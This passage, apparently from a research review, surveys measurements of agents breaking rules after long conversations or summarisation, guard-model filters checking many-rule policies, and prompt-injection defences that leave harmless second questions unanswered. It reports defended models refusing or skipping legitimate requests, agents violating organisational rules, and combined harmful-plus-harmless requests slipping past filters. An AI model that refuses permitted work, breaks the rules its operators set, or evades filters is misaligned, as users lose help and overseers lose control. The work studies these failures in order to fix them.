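| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.2% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 31.1% |

The models often broke the rule when a long conversation separated it from the request. A long conversation or an earlier rule alone did little harm.

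Even a small risk adds up over a long job. If an agent has a 1% risk of breaking the rule at each opportunity, regardless of how well it has behaved so far, it has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 opportunities.

Software that summarises old conversation to save space can remove a rule. In *Governance Decay* (2026), models never broke a rule that was fully visible, but broke it 30% of the time after one such summary. One model, GLM, broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never broke it after the researchers put it back. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety norms that models had learned in training.

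Repeating the relevant rule next to the request is an easy remedy, as the first column of the table suggests. Shen and colleagues automated this step and added a program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. With both measures in place, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in their tests.

### Filters that check many rules

Many companies also use a filter, often called a guard model, to check conversations against their policy. A filter that checks 30 rules at once also receives a combined prompt.

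In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models which rules a conversation had broken, giving them either the whole policy or one rule at a time. The scores show how often a model's list of broken rules matched the correct list, averaged over four levels of strictness.

| Model and policy | Whole policy | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, about 16 independent rules | 70.7% | 64.5% |
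| GPT-5.5, about 29 rules with exceptions and conditions | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, about 16 independent rules | 56.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, about 29 rules with exceptions and conditions | 12.1% | 64.7% |

GPT-5.5 did no worse when given 16 independent rules together than when given one at a time. The large gains from giving it one rule at a time came on policies in which one rule could cancel or tighten another. Part of those gains came from the researchers' help, because they had already organised the relevant parts of the policy in the one-rule version. On a third set of policies, written in invented terms, GPT-5.5 scored about 32% with either method.

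*DynaGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models were less accurate on policies with more than 40 rules than on policies with one. Training may reduce this drop. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small filter on policies with 1 to 100 rules. On new examples with policies in the same range, it was 89.3% accurate, compared with 59.0% for the model it was built from. However, that average combines short and long policies, so it doesn't show whether accuracy still falls as rules are added. The score also measures only whether the filter could tell if a conversation broke any rule, which is easier than identifying the rules it broke.

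### Harmless second questions that get no answer

Some defences against prompt injection change the model itself. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Developers train the model on examples of such attacks until it stops following the injected instructions.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this training affects ordinary requests. It used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and versions of each trained with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. All the prompts were harmless exam questions from three benchmarks, asked one at a time as a baseline and then in random pairs from the same benchmark. These are the results on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

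| Model | First question: no answer | First question: correct | Second question: no answer | Second question: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 68.0% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 55.0% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 45.5% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 29.9% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 30.8% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

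The defended models answered nearly every first question but skipped between a third and nine-tenths of the second ones. On graduate-level science questions, they skipped 34% to 74% of the second questions.

The paper calls these missing answers refusals, but they include any response from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer. A model that silently skipped the second question therefore scores the same as one that declined to answer it.

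The two Llama rows with defences probably overstate the problem. In Llama's prompts, the second question was in a separate input field, which normally holds outside data. StruQ and SecAlign train models to give instructions priority over the contents of that field, so they are partly meant to make the model ignore a question there, although the system prompt did ask for both answers. In Mistral's prompts, both questions were in the same field, so its 62% and 90% are better evidence that the defences reject legitimate requests.

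It is also unclear whether the undefended models answered the questions in pairs. The main text says they took both versions of the test, but an appendix describes their rows in the table as results for single questions. If the appendix is right, comparing those rows with the others mixes the effect of the defence with that of pairing. This uncertainty doesn't affect the gap between first and second questions within each defended model.

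In a further test that avoids this problem, the researchers gave Mistral, with and without StruQ, 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each. Without StruQ, the model answered at about the same rate in every position. With StruQ, its response rate dropped sharply at the second question, and its accuracy fell steadily from one position to the next.

### How position becomes a sign of danger

The researchers' explanation is that most training examples place an attack after a legitimate request, and the training only labels each prompt as safe or as an attack. Suppose half of the training prompts contain one harmless request and the other half contain a harmless request followed by an injected one. A model that never responds to a second request would get every example right without learning anything about harmful intent. Only examples with a harmless second request would reveal the mistake, and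 the training data lacked them.

This kind of shortcut fits the sharp drop at the second question, but the researchers didn't retrain a model to confirm it. They suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, but don't say how much this would weaken protection against real attacks.

The researchers did find direct evidence of a similar shortcut in separate filters, which reacted to words common in attacks. ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9% of a set of harmless prompts containing such words, and 23.8% after the words were removed. The false alarms that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to trigger on long keyword lists may have a similar cause.

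Mistral's accuracy on first questions was about 15 points lower with either defence, although it answered almost all of them, so a question's position can't explain all the damage. The researchers attribute the drop to the narrow range of topics in the defence training.

### Lower quality is not a safeguard

Combining requests can also help an attacker. *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that filters were less likely to catch a harmful request when it was combined with a harmless one.

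If combining tasks makes a model's answers worse, an attack that relies on a combined request will get worse answers too. On Olympiad problems, adding one other problem lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 8 to 17 percentage points. Answers to harmful tasks that need equally long reasoning would probably also get worse, which may make the attack less useful for difficult technical work. This is an inference, since the experiments that measured the loss used only harmless tasks.

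Developers shouldn't rely on the accuracy loss from combined prompts as protection against harmful requests. Single facts and other short answers lose little or no accuracy in combined prompts, and for some harmful requests a short answer is all the attacker needs. Even on hard problems, a correct answer is less likely but still possible. The loss also seems to be shrinking, since Qwen3.8-27B lost less accuracy than older open models. Jiang and colleagues also report that models stayed useful on harmless combined tasks.

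### Scoring each part of a request

A test of combined requests should record separately whether the model answered and whether the answer was correct. When Mistral with StruQ answered the second MMLU question, it was right about 51% of the time, compared with 31% for the first. The questions it answered may have been easier, but missing answers account for the drop in its score. Llama 3 with SecAlign was right 45% of the time when it answered the second question, compared with 57% for the first, so the answers it did give to second questions were worse.

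Measuring only accuracy can miss the problem completely. None of the models solved any AIME problem, with or without a defence, so accuracy couldn't fall. But the share of second problems left unanswered rose from zero for Mistral to 40% with StruQ.

A model that answers a harmful request incorrectly has still tried to comply. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests sent alone and answers 8 correctly, but refuses only 70 when the same requests are sent in combined prompts, and again answers 8 correctly. The number of correct answers would be the same, although the model tried to answer 20 more requests. A more capable model might answer those correctly.

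The same applies to agents. In Shen and colleagues' long conversations with an earlier rule, Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule in 88% of the jobs it finished, and Qwen3.5-4B in 40%. Across all runs, Llama finished the job but broke the rule less often than Qwen (25.0% against 31.1%), because Llama finished only 28.5% of its jobs and Qwen finished 78.1%.

The grader or filter also needs to judge each part of a request separately. If a prompt contains one harmful and one harmless question, the right response answers only the harmless one, but a single label for the whole response can't distinguish that from answering only the harmful one. Each judgment should still take the full conversation into account, because another part may change what a request means or which exception applies.
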